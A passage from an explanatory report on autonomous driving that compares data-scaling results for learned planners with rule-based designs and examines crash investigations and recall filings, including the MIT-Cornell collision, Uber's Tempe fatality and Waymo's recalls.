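The team then briefly trained each network to plan for Waymo's car along a given route, and let it drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell with scale, so better prediction went with better driving. Earlier nuPlan results for PDM-Open, the planner that could not detect traffic, had shown that the two do not always go together. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that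 earlier studies compared different kinds of model, whereas theirs changed only the scale. However, their failure count includes hesitation as well as collisions, and they caution that their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for driving.

These networks received each road user's position, heading, speed and bounding box, the road as labelled line segments, and the state of the traffic lights, but no camera images. This is a hand-defined interface, much like the one between perception and planning in a classical stack. The results support the critics' case for replacing hand-written planners, because a learned planner kept improving. But the hand-defined interface, which critics also object to, did not prevent that improvement, at least over the range Waymo tested.

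The interface may still impose a limit. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the errors better than one that keeps falling. The Waymo team thinks the most likely causes are the size of the dataset, the overlap between training examples, and the basic set of perception features the networks received. Only the last would support critics of the classical design, and testing it would require repeating the study with richer input.

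### How much data halves the error

Scaling studies usually describe falling error with a power law:

error = c + a × D^(−b)

This is the earlier formula relating failures to effort, with the amount of data, D, as the effort. If c is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured b for a system that learned by imitation from up to 4 million recorded demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. The team, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker Li Auto, gave it camera images, lidar readings, traffic-light states and a route. The system has separate parts for mapping, detection, motion prediction and planning, but they learn together. The average distance between its planned path and the human's fell with an exponent of 0.188, and the fitted curve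 had no floor. Since

2^(1/0.188) ≈ 40

halving the error would take 40 times the data, or 1.2 million hours. Cutting it tenfold would take about 210,000 times the data, or roughly 6 billion hours.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a simpler network on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. The network turned one front-camera image, the car's current motion and an instruction such as "lane change left" into a path for the next 3 seconds. The training and test areas did not overlap, so the results measure performance on unfamiliar roads.

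This curve was steeper, with an exponent of about 0.4, but it had a high floor. At 8,192 hours, the floor made up about 93% of the error, so even unlimited data would have reduced the error by less than 7%. The team estimated that a 5% reduction would take another 273,000 hours of data.

That floor depends partly on the network. A network with 31.5 million parameters needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the result that one with 18.4 million reached at 8,192 hours. An exponent therefore describes one model on one dataset and is weak evidence about learned driving in general. Extrapolation also tends to underestimate the data needed. A curve fitted to the runs up to 2,048 hours predicted that an error would be reached at 4,793 hours, but reaching it took 8,192.

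The gains were smaller when these systems had to steer. Zheng and colleagues found no power law in 100 closed-loop scenarios reconstructed from recordings. Scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data, but safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first and then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly, which the team blamed partly on causal confusion. Naumann and colleagues tested their networks on two simulated motorways with little traffic. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped increasing at around 1 km, after 256 hours of training data. Enlarging the planning component did not help, nor did altering the training images to resemble the simulator's. Naumann's team attributed the plateau partly to the drift that Ross and Bagnell had analysed.

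The three studies differ in too many ways to show why systems trained on camera images stopped improving in closed loop while planners that receive boxes did not. The type of input may be the reason, but Waymo also had about 15 times as many hours of data as Zheng's team and 55 times as many as NVIDIA's. Simulation may also matter, because a simulator can reproduce a list of boxes almost perfectly, whereas artificial images always differ somewhat from real ones.

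### Getting more out of each recording

A recording of a human's path gives a large network little to learn from, because it provides only a few numbers for each street scene. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) also trains networks to predict camera images, to try to get more from the same recordings. It adapts two general-purpose models, Emu3 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the networks' average distance from the human's path, in metres, over 100 difficult scenarios.

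| Network and training | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, path only | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Emu3, path and images | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, path only | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, path and images | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

When trained on paths alone, Emu3 gained almost nothing from the last hundredfold increase in data. Training it to predict images as well removed this plateau. Qwen2.5-VL kept improving with or without image prediction. At the largest scale, image prediction barely changed its path error but lowered its collision rate by 16%. The plateau was therefore specific to one network and one way of training it, rather than a general limit on imitation.

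The gains still required a lot of data. The steepest improvement over the last hundredfold increase in data, from an error of 1.60 metres to 1.06 metres, corresponds to an exponent of about 0.09. At that rate, halving the error takes about 2,200 times as much data. This estimate rests on only two points, but it is consistent with the exponent of less than 0.1 that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua gave for large learned models.

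*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits scaling curves for models that generate driving video, but it measures only the quality of the video model and does not measure driving performance.

### Why rare failures can outlast a falling average

Suppose 999 scenes in 1,000 are ordinary, with an average error of 1 metre, and one is unusual, with an error of 5 metres. If more data halve the error only in the ordinary scenes, the overall average falls by almost half, from 1.004 metres to 0.5045, even though the car is no better in the scene most likely to cause a crash.

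Driving data contain far more of some manoeuvres than others. NVIDIA's recordings were 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. After training on 8,192 hours of data, the error at the end of the predicted path was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns, even though turning is not a rare manoeuvre.

Rare situations also appear in few training examples. If a situation makes up one demonstration in 100,000, a set of 4 million contains about 40 examples of it. Suppose the error in that situation falls as a power law in the number of those examples, with an exponent of 0.188. Halving the error then takes about 1,600 examples. A developer who collects driving at random needs about 160 million demonstrations to get that many, while a developer who can search for the situation needs only about 1,560 more examples.

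Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of targeted collection. One of their system's weak points was joining a fast main road from a side road, which accounted for only 643 of 2 million demonstrations. They raised the number to 2,569 while keeping the total constant, and the error in that situation fell by about a quarter. Their power law predicts nearly the same gain from quadrupling the whole dataset, which would have taken 6 million more demonstrations. Targeting needs far fewer new demonstrations, but someone first has to know which situation to look for, as engineers do when they write rules.

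The best evidence that learning can overcome this problem comes from another of the team's experiments. They removed two of their 23 types of situation from training: steering round an obstacle on a motorway, and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the system did worse on these than on similar situations it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, and the system did better on the motorway obstacle than on the comparison cases. It had apparently learned fast driving and low-speed steering round obstacles separately, then combined them. Advocates of learned driving are counting on this kind of generalisation. However, the test was open-loop, and both situations were new combinations of familiar parts.

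More worryingly, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that planners that learned by imitation stopped improving in closed-loop tests after about 20,000 training scenes. Planners that learned by trial and error had far fewer collisions and covered 99% of the distance to their goals after training on at most 10,000 scenes. Both kinds were trained on positions and map data from Waymo's public dataset, excluding scenes with traffic lights.

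To find out what the planners had learned, Jeon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a nearby vehicle's future position from a planner's internal numbers. With more data, the planners became better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles. But in near-collisions, they often predicted the dangerous vehicle's movement too late. When the team corrected this prediction inside the network, the planned path became safer. The planners also drove worse when the team removed random vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier. Some of their skill therefore depended on accidental patterns in traffic, which a good average score had hidden.

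### The missing curve for rule-based planners

Nobody appears to have published the same curve for a rule-based planner. More recordings do not change a planner whose rules are fixed, so its benchmark results give a single point rather than a curve. *DriveZero* (2026), for example, lists six nuPlan scores for the rule-based PDM-Closed, averaging 84.5, compared with an average of 93.0 for its own learned planner. A fair curve would plot failures against the hours engineers spent on the rules, but companies rarely disclose those hours. California's disengagement figures come closest, but the roads, cars and reporting companies changed from year to year.

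Without such a curve, the scaling studies can show that learned planners improve with data, but not that they improve faster or for less money than rules do. If rules improved with engineering hours at an exponent of 0.188, halving their failures would also take 40 times as many hours. Critics expect rules to improve more slowly than that because new rules interfere with old ones, but they have not measured the effect.

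The other modules of a classical stack can also benefit from more data. *STELLAR* (2026) reports that a perception-only network kept improving, with diminishing returns, as its developers enlarged it and increased its training examples from 3.2 million to 51.2 million. Improvement with data therefore comes from the learned parts of a system, and most classical stacks now have some.

### Wayve's moves to new countries, vehicles and cities

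Hawke and colleagues predicted in 2021 that a learned driving system would move to new areas with relative ease. Their company, Wayve, has since published its own measurements of how its product handles such moves.

Wayve expanded to the United States in October 2024 and collected 500 hours of American driving data over eight weeks. According to UKTN's *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* (2025), the company said its software then performed as well as it had in British tests. The company's release, which Automotive World carried, used the weaker phrase "approaching UK-equivalent performance".

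Five hundred hours is far less data than the scaling studies used, and the car had to learn to drive on the other side of the road. But the network had already trained on British driving, and how impressive it is to match its British performance depends on how well it drove in Britain.

According to the same release, training on British, American and German data together worked better in each country than training on local data alone. This suggests that some of what the network learns in one country is useful in the others.

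The evidence on new vehicles is more limited. Autonomous Vehicle International repeats Wayve's statement that its model has adapted to different vehicles in Britain, and EVMagz reports that fitting it to a carmaker's planned production vehicle in Japan took minimal hardware changes. The truck developer Waabi reports that its software drove a new Volvo truck without additional data or retraining. Waabi describes the truck as "fully performant" from the first mile, but that phrase is not a measurement of how well it drove.

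Wayve's broadest test was a tour of 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports more than 10,000 hours of driving, half of it in dense urban areas, with one model, no HD maps and no retraining for any region. A person supervised the driving and had to be ready to take over.

Some of the cities were newer to Wayve than others. Its test fleet had never driven in 62% of them, but for 47% of the 90 the company already had a little data from carmakers or other fleets. Only 14%, about 13 cities, were entirely absent from its data. By February 2026, the total had passed 500 cities, according to a Wayve announcement published by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Wayve calls this driving "zero-shot", which it defines as driving without fine-tuning for the particular city. Under that definition, a city can still appear in the training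 data, which came from more than 70 countries.

The tour is good evidence that a car can drive in many cities without an HD map or separate tuning for each. Boss could not have done this, since it depended on a hand-traced map. The tour is much weaker evidence about safety, because Wayve does not report an intervention rate. Ten thousand hours at 20 miles an hour is 200,000 miles, or a little over 2,000 miles per city. The distance per city is about a fifth of the distance between dangerous surprises in Koopman's example. Technical scalability requires driving "well enough for deployment", and the published figures do not show whether Wayve's car met that standard, even for supervised use.

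### Boston to Singapore and other independent tests

Academic researchers have far less data than Wayve, but they publish error rates. Many use nuScenes, a public set of about 15 hours of driving in Boston and in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. They usually train and test on both cities, which can hide a model's failure to transfer what it learned in one city to the other.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports what happened when an end-to-end network called SparseDrive trained on Boston alone:

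| Test area | Distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

Letting the network adjust itself during the test recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost accuracy. The training method also matters. *RoCA* (2025) describes an added module that cut the collision rate of another Boston-trained network in Singapore by more than half, without using any data from Singapore. These results show that end-to-end training alone does not make a system transferable, though a network trained in dozens of countries might not fail in the same way.

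The failure may also begin before planning, when the system perceives the street. *CityGen* (2026) proposes training systems on data from Singapore and testing them in Boston on object detection and scene labelling as well as planning, so that researchers can tell whether an error began in perception or in planning.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) gave their planner a map and the positions of nearby vehicles, so it did not need perception. After learning to imitate human drivers in Boston, the planner reached its goal in 42% of short simulated trips in Singapore. The team then had copies of it practise driving among one another on Singapore's map, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. Training also discouraged the planner from straying far from the human driving style it had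 learned in Boston. It then reached its goal in over 90% of trips and drove more like Singapore's human drivers, although it had never trained on recordings of them.

This is the strongest independent evidence that learned driving can carry over to new places with little extra effort. It depends on a detailed map and a hand-defined description of traffic, both of which the critics wanted to remove. The map made it possible to build a practice version of the city before any car drove there. However, the trips lasted only nine seconds, and the simulated traffic consisted only of vehicles.

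What a network learns from rare situations can also carry over between cities. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turns dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 cities into simulated scenes. Training a network on scenes from Los Angeles alone reduced its path error in most of the other cities, including ones it had never seen. In terms of Koopman's example, scenes from one city helped with a whole family of surprises. However, path error does not show whether the car would have got through the roadworks safely.

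Rule-based planners seldom appear in these tests. In the 2017 CARLA comparison, the classical stack and the imitation-learning driver both did much worse in a new town. AdaptiveDriver, a newer rule-based planner described by Wang and colleagues, uses a learned model of local traffic to adjust its behaviour to a new city. They judge that it generalises modestly to unseen nuPlan cities, and it still needs recordings from each new city to calibrate the traffic model. Wayve's learned driver also needed local recordings when it moved to the United States.

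## Crash investigations and failure reports

Benchmark scores and scaling curves measure how often a driving system fails, but they rarely show why. Crash investigators study a single failure and use the car's logs to work out what each part of the software passed to the next. If hand-defined interfaces or hand-written rules cause failures in unfamiliar situations, these logs are the best place to look for evidence.

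### Two robots at a junction

About four and a half hours into the Urban Challenge final, MIT's Talos and Cornell University's Skynet collided at walking pace where a single-lane road joined the main circuit. Both cars had only scrapes and finished the race. The two teams then combined their logs to investigate the crash and reported the results in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008).

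Skynet's trouble began with the shape of its lane. The software drew each lane as a straight-sided polygon around DARPA's waypoints, which worked on straight roads and gentle curves. On this sharp turn, the polygon left out much of the real lane, and concrete barriers took up a large part of the rest. Skynet's planner never produced a path outside the polygon, so a small error in the measured position of a barrier could leave it with no path at all. The car then braked. In the half-minute or so that spectators found so strange, the following happened:

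1. The tracker matched some sensor readings to the wrong object and reported an obstacle that did not exist. Skynet braked hard.
2. The tracker deleted this phantom after about 2 seconds, but by then the planner had declared the lane blocked. That triggered a recovery routine, and Skynet reversed by one car length.
3. Skynet tried the turn again, this time ignoring small obstacles. Slight errors in the laser readings made the turn look impossible once more, so the routine dropped the lane boundaries.
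4. The planner still found no path. The routine did not allow a second reverse, in case the car went back and forth for ever, so Skynet started a timer and waited.
5. As Talos came past on the left, the readings shifted slightly. The planner found a path, and Skynet drove forward.

In Skynet's software, the planning layer that monitored other vehicles ignored Talos at that moment because Talos was outside the lane polygon, and the layer that calculated the path ignored it because it was not yet in the way. The lasers on Skynet's sides could not measure speed. The tracker did not register Talos as a moving object until one second before the collision, when Skynet already had a barrier on one side and Talos on the other.

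Talos should have queued behind the DARPA car that was following Skynet, but a bug in its drivable-area map had made the lane 3 metres too wide, so Talos squeezed past the DARPA car. Talos's tracker classed objects as static unless they were moving faster than 3 metres per second. Skynet was moving at 1.5 metres per second, so Talos's planner received it as a cluster of static obstacles, with no forecast of movement, and planned a path through the gap between them and the edge of the lane. Talos then turned right to line up with the new lane, just as Skynet moved into the same space. If Skynet had been going faster than 3 metres per second, the software would have marked the area ahead of it as off limits and Talos would have given way.

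About half a second before impact, Talos's planner could no longer find a safe path, partly because it would not cross the lane boundary. The road was one-way, so crossing it would not have put Talos in front of oncoming traffic. Both teams had tuned their cars to get into lane quickly because one of the qualifying tests had heavy oncoming traffic. That tuning suited one part of the air base but not another, which is a small version of the re-tuning problem that the Lyft group described.

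The speed threshold had already caused a collision an hour and a half earlier, when Talos hit another robot, Caroline, which was also creeping forward and which Talos also treated as a static obstacle. Later, Talos turned across the path of a third robot, Ben, for the same reason. Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots during the race, and this error contributed to three of them.

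MIT's engineers used a high threshold because it suppressed most false alarms caused by the laser scanner's own movement. As a scanner moves, it detects more or less of each object, which can make a stationary object appear to move. In one case, Talos's scanner picked up a patch of wall through a narrow gap, and the software reported a fast-approaching car.

The team had chosen the two categories to solve an earlier problem. Until the summer of 2007, Talos's software had tried to label objects as "vehicle" or "non-vehicle". On one run, the tracker briefly lost a car at a junction and gave it a new identification number when it found it again. The junction software treated the car as a new arrival, and Talos went out of turn. The team decided that the later modules relied too heavily on the labels, so it replaced them with "static" and "moving". This worked better overall, but the new interface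 could not represent a stationary car that might set off at any moment. Human drivers allow for this without thinking. Earlier in the race, a DARPA driver had steered onto the kerb to avoid passing close in front of Skynet, although Skynet was paused.

The collision therefore supports the objection to hand-defined interfaces. Talos's tracker estimated a velocity for every object, but the planner did not receive the low values. Passing them on with a measure of confidence might have made the planner leave more room, but many of them were noise, so this would not have fully solved the problem. When the teams later ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded data, it found Skynet and the DARPA car in only a fraction of the frames and reported other vehicles among the trees. The teams point out that even a perfect detector could not have predicted that a stop-start car was about to move.

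Fletcher and colleagues identify seven contributing factors and argue that all except the lane-widening bug were "more than just bugs" because they reflected hard trade-offs in perception and planning. Their argument is convincing for the two trackers. Cornell's assigned readings to objects early and detected a phantom object, while MIT's required strong evidence of movement and missed a real car. A learned tracker would face the same trade-off, though it could use more cues. The argument is less convincing for Skynet's lane polygon, since a curved lane boundary might have prevented much of the trouble.

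### Boss's mistakes

Boss won the race with faults of its own. Urmson and colleagues describe six incidents in the qualifying tests and the final:

| Incident | What the software registered | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying: stopped at a corner for about 20 seconds | Other cars about to enter its lane | The team had drawn the lanes incorrectly on the map |
| Qualifying: stuck after backing off a kerb | A dust cloud in front and a tree branch behind, both as obstacles | A special rule kept obstacles in the sensors' blind spot |
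| Qualifying: backed away from two parked cars | Too little room to pass | The settings were too cautious, and a bug placed the recovery goal 30 metres behind the car |
| Final: hesitated when leaving a dirt road | The ground, as an obstacle | The main laser scanner was slightly out of calibration |
| Final: swerved towards a concrete barrier | An oncoming vehicle turning into its lane | Another robot partly hid the vehicle, and the software misjudged its direction |
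| Final: made a U-turn at a stop line | A car still waiting ahead after it had gone | A bug stopped the planner from updating its list of vehicles |

The U-turn added 2.7 km to Boss's route. In four of the six incidents, someone had made an ordinary mistake in drawing the map, calibrating a sensor or writing code. A learned driving system would also get false readings from a badly calibrated laser, although it might have less hand-written code in which a list could go out of date.

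The incident with the parked cars comes closest to the critics' objection. The cars did not stick out far enough into the road for the perception software to class them as stopped vehicles, so the motion planner had to treat them as plain obstacles. But the planner had their correct positions, and Boss would probably have got past them with more suitable settings.

None of the six incidents ended Boss's run. In most of them, the recovery system or repeated replanning got the car moving again. Skynet's recovery routine also worked as designed, but it made the car reverse and hesitate in front of another robot whose software could not represent a hesitating car. Testing each car alone would not have revealed this interaction.

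### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

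Uber's software followed the classical design. It used an HD map of the route, labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and predicted the object's path partly from that label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It also used an object's previous positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

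| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
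| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors tracked Herzberg until the crash, and her successive positions showed her crossing the road towards the car's lane. But the software kept changing how it labelled her, and each time it discarded those positions and started again. Whenever a label lasted long enough for the software to estimate her direction, it predicted that she would travel along the road, not across it.

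The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. That label alone might not have been enough, because Uber's design did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crossing intended to cross. The software could have used her speed and direction to predict that she would cross, but only if the pedestrian label had remained stable.

A correct prediction would have helped even 2.5 seconds before impact. The car was then about 48 metres from the point of collision, travelling at 44.6 mph. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have stopped just in time.

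The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but preventing it required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases the design suppressed braking for one second so that the software could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. The software did not warn the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. It sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

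Uber had limited the braking to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, the same concern that led to Talos's speed threshold. The consequences were much worse in Tempe. Police estimated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard starting 1.2 seconds before impact, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 20 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated its system with ideal sensors and 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

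### What Uber could have foreseen

Hawke and colleagues give a person walking a bicycle as an example of a situation that engineers' categories may not fit, and the Tempe crash involved the same situation. The crash is strong evidence that labels can do harm when later modules depend on them too heavily. But the interface did have a pedestrian category, and the car had recorded the positions that would have revealed the woman's path. The rule that discarded those positions was the more direct fault, and Uber could change it without adding a category or merging any modules.

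After the crash, Uber revised the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). A replay of a known crash is an easy test to pass, and Boss's team had warned about teaching to the test. Still, critics of hand-written software tend to expect each repair to cover only one case, and this one should help with any moving object whose label keeps changing, which is a whole family of surprises in the sense of Koopman's example.

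Uber knew that people sometimes crossed the road away from a crossing. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians, and their training covered the situation. The company had left a known gap in the software and relied on the operator to deal with it.

That safeguard was weak because of how Uber managed its tests. The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber could check operators' behaviour but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

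The label rule, the failure to account for jaywalking and the one-second pause were therefore faults in the software's design. Disabling the Volvo's braking, removing the second operator and failing to supervise the remaining one were management decisions. Those decisions would have been just as dangerous in a car with an end-to-end network, which would also have made mistakes during development.

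### Waymo's recalls

Driverless cars have no operator to catch such mistakes, so their developers' recall filings are a useful record of what still goes wrong. Waymo's cars use more machine learning than Uber's did in 2018. Waymo reports safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. A recall usually means a software update, and the number of vehicles recalled includes all those that ran the affected software, whether or not they malfunctioned.

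In June 2024, Waymo recalled 672 cars after an unoccupied one hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over. Waymo told NHTSA that such a collision could happen when the perception software gave a pole a low "damage score", a rating of how much harm hitting it would do, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable road. The car could detect the pole, but the perception software passed the wrong score to the planner. The failure occurred at the interface between perception and planning, although that interface could have carried the correct score.

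Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded, so it is unclear whether perception or planning was at fault. A thin chain is hard for any sensor to detect, but driving into a gate that the software has already detected would be a planning error.

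Waymo gave a much fuller explanation for its cars' failures at school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then set off again too soon. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

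Wu and colleagues described this kind of side effect in classical stacks, where a change to one module disrupts another that had adapted to it. The new prediction method may even have been more accurate overall. The filing does not state whether the feature for priority vehicles was a written rule or something the software had learned. Retraining an end-to-end network can also change behaviour that its developers meant to leave alone, and they may find the cause harder to trace.

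Waymo noticed the behaviour in October and had updated every affected car by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that a year later, in November 2026, the regulator began examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was complete.

Incidents did not necessarily become more frequent after the repair, even though most of them happened then. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and nearly 12 months passed between the repair and NHTSA's query. If all the incidents occurred in those 14 months at a constant rate, about 86% would have come after the repair. If only slightly more than half did, the monthly rate fell by more than 80%. The repair did not eliminate the problem, but these figures are not enough to determine how much it helped.

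### Floodwater, roadworks and power cuts

Waymo's 2026 recalls involve situations closer to the long tail. On 20 April, an unoccupied car encountered a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road that it could not safely cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In its summary of the defect, NHTSA (2026) warns that the cars may slow down and then drive into standing water. Slowing suggests the software detected something unusual, but judging the depth of water is harder than detecting it. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

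In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past signs announcing that the ramp was closed. Waymo left the cause field blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An outdated map could have contributed, since a map made before a ramp closed no longer matches the road, but so could a failure to read the signs or act on them.

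Similar behaviour led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to bar Waymo from the state's freeways in November. The department said that three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that a fourth had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car that was deliberately holding back traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and that 4,488 vehicles were recalled.

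Developers are familiar with roadworks and police officers directing traffic, but these situations vary in countless ways. Waymo had to address closed freeway lanes again a little over five months after its first recall over closed freeway construction zones. This suggests that using more machine learning in the software has not made it easy to fix a whole class of unexpected situations at once. However, Waymo's system still has separate parts, so its difficulties do not show whether a network without them would do better.

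On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Boss's team had proposed remote help in 2008 and warned against cars that request it too often. Waymo's rule for dark lights was sensible, and each request may have been reasonable, but the system failed because many junctions lost power together. A test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this problem.

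### Tesla's investigations

Tesla describes its current driving software as an end-to-end network, so its failures would make a useful comparison. But a human driver supervises the system in most of its customers' cars, and there is much less public information about what happens inside it.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the software that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving could detect and respond to poor visibility. It followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla relies on cameras, so the choice of sensors is one possible explanation, and that choice is unrelated to whether the software is modular. A year later, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that cars using the software had driven through red lights and into oncoming lanes.

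These reports describe what the cars did, but they do not establish whether the network failed to detect a red light or detected it and drove on anyway. Running a red light is the kind of mistake Urmson expected from a system trained on human driving, since people sometimes do it too. The reports fit his prediction but do not confirm it, because a perception error would look the same from outside.

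Tesla has also had trouble with supervision. In December 2023, it recalled about two million cars because the controls in its Autopilot driver-assistance system might not keep drivers attentive. After further crashes, NHTSA began examining in April 2024 whether the remedy was adequate. As in Tempe, the driving software and human supervision can fail separately, and a crash may require both to fail.

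### Why modular faults are easier to find

The NTSB could list the changing labels that Uber's perception software gave Herzberg, timed to a tenth of a second, because the software had to pass a label to the next module. MIT and Cornell could find the 3-metre bug and the 3-metre-per-second threshold because engineers had written both into code. An end-to-end network may not produce a record like this unless its developers add readable outputs or examine its internal numbers afterwards, as Jeon and colleagues did with their planners.

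Failures in modular systems are easier to trace to a specific fault, which biases the published record against those systems. Suppose a modular system and an end-to-end one each fail 100 times, and investigators can trace 80 of the modular failures to a specific fault but only 20 of the end-to-end failures. A catalogue of explained failures would contain four times as many modular faults, even though both systems failed equally often. Tracing failures also helps developers, because Uber could not have corrected its rule about past positions without knowing that the rule was to blame.

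How much an account reveals also depends on who writes it. The MIT and Cornell engineers were academics explaining a collision after a race, and they published their robots' faults in detail. The NTSB is independent, but it relied on data from Uber. Waymo writes its own recall filings and can choose how much to explain. Its filing on gates is vague and its filing on school buses is precise, but this may reflect how the filings were drafted more than how well Waymo understood the two faults.

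Case reports also lack the total number of encounters, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Waymo's filing does not give the number of school bus encounters, and twelve citations would be a much worse record in a thousand encounters than in a million. When Waymo announced that recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A car can be unusually safe around pedestrians in general and still have a serious fault at school buses.

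Engineers have to run a different design on the same sensor data to find out whether it would have avoided a particular crash. Fletcher and colleagues did this for a single module, a vehicle detector, using Talos's recordings, and found that it would have helped only some of the time. Testing a complete end-to-end driver this way would require the raw sensor recordings and a simulation of how other road users would have reacted to it, and recall filings contain neither.

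## What developers say is in their driving systems now

Most of the leading developers say they have replaced the rule-based planner with a learned one. They still disagree about HD maps, whether the software should produce a readable list of objects, and how far separate checks should be able to override the network. Developers' talks and blog posts give more detail than recall filings, which seldom show how much of a car's software engineers wrote by hand, but the companies choose what to include.

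### Waymo's three networks and a checker

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company blog post from December 2025, describes a driving system with three large learned parts:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It produces a list of objects, labels for them, and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that acquire their meaning during training.
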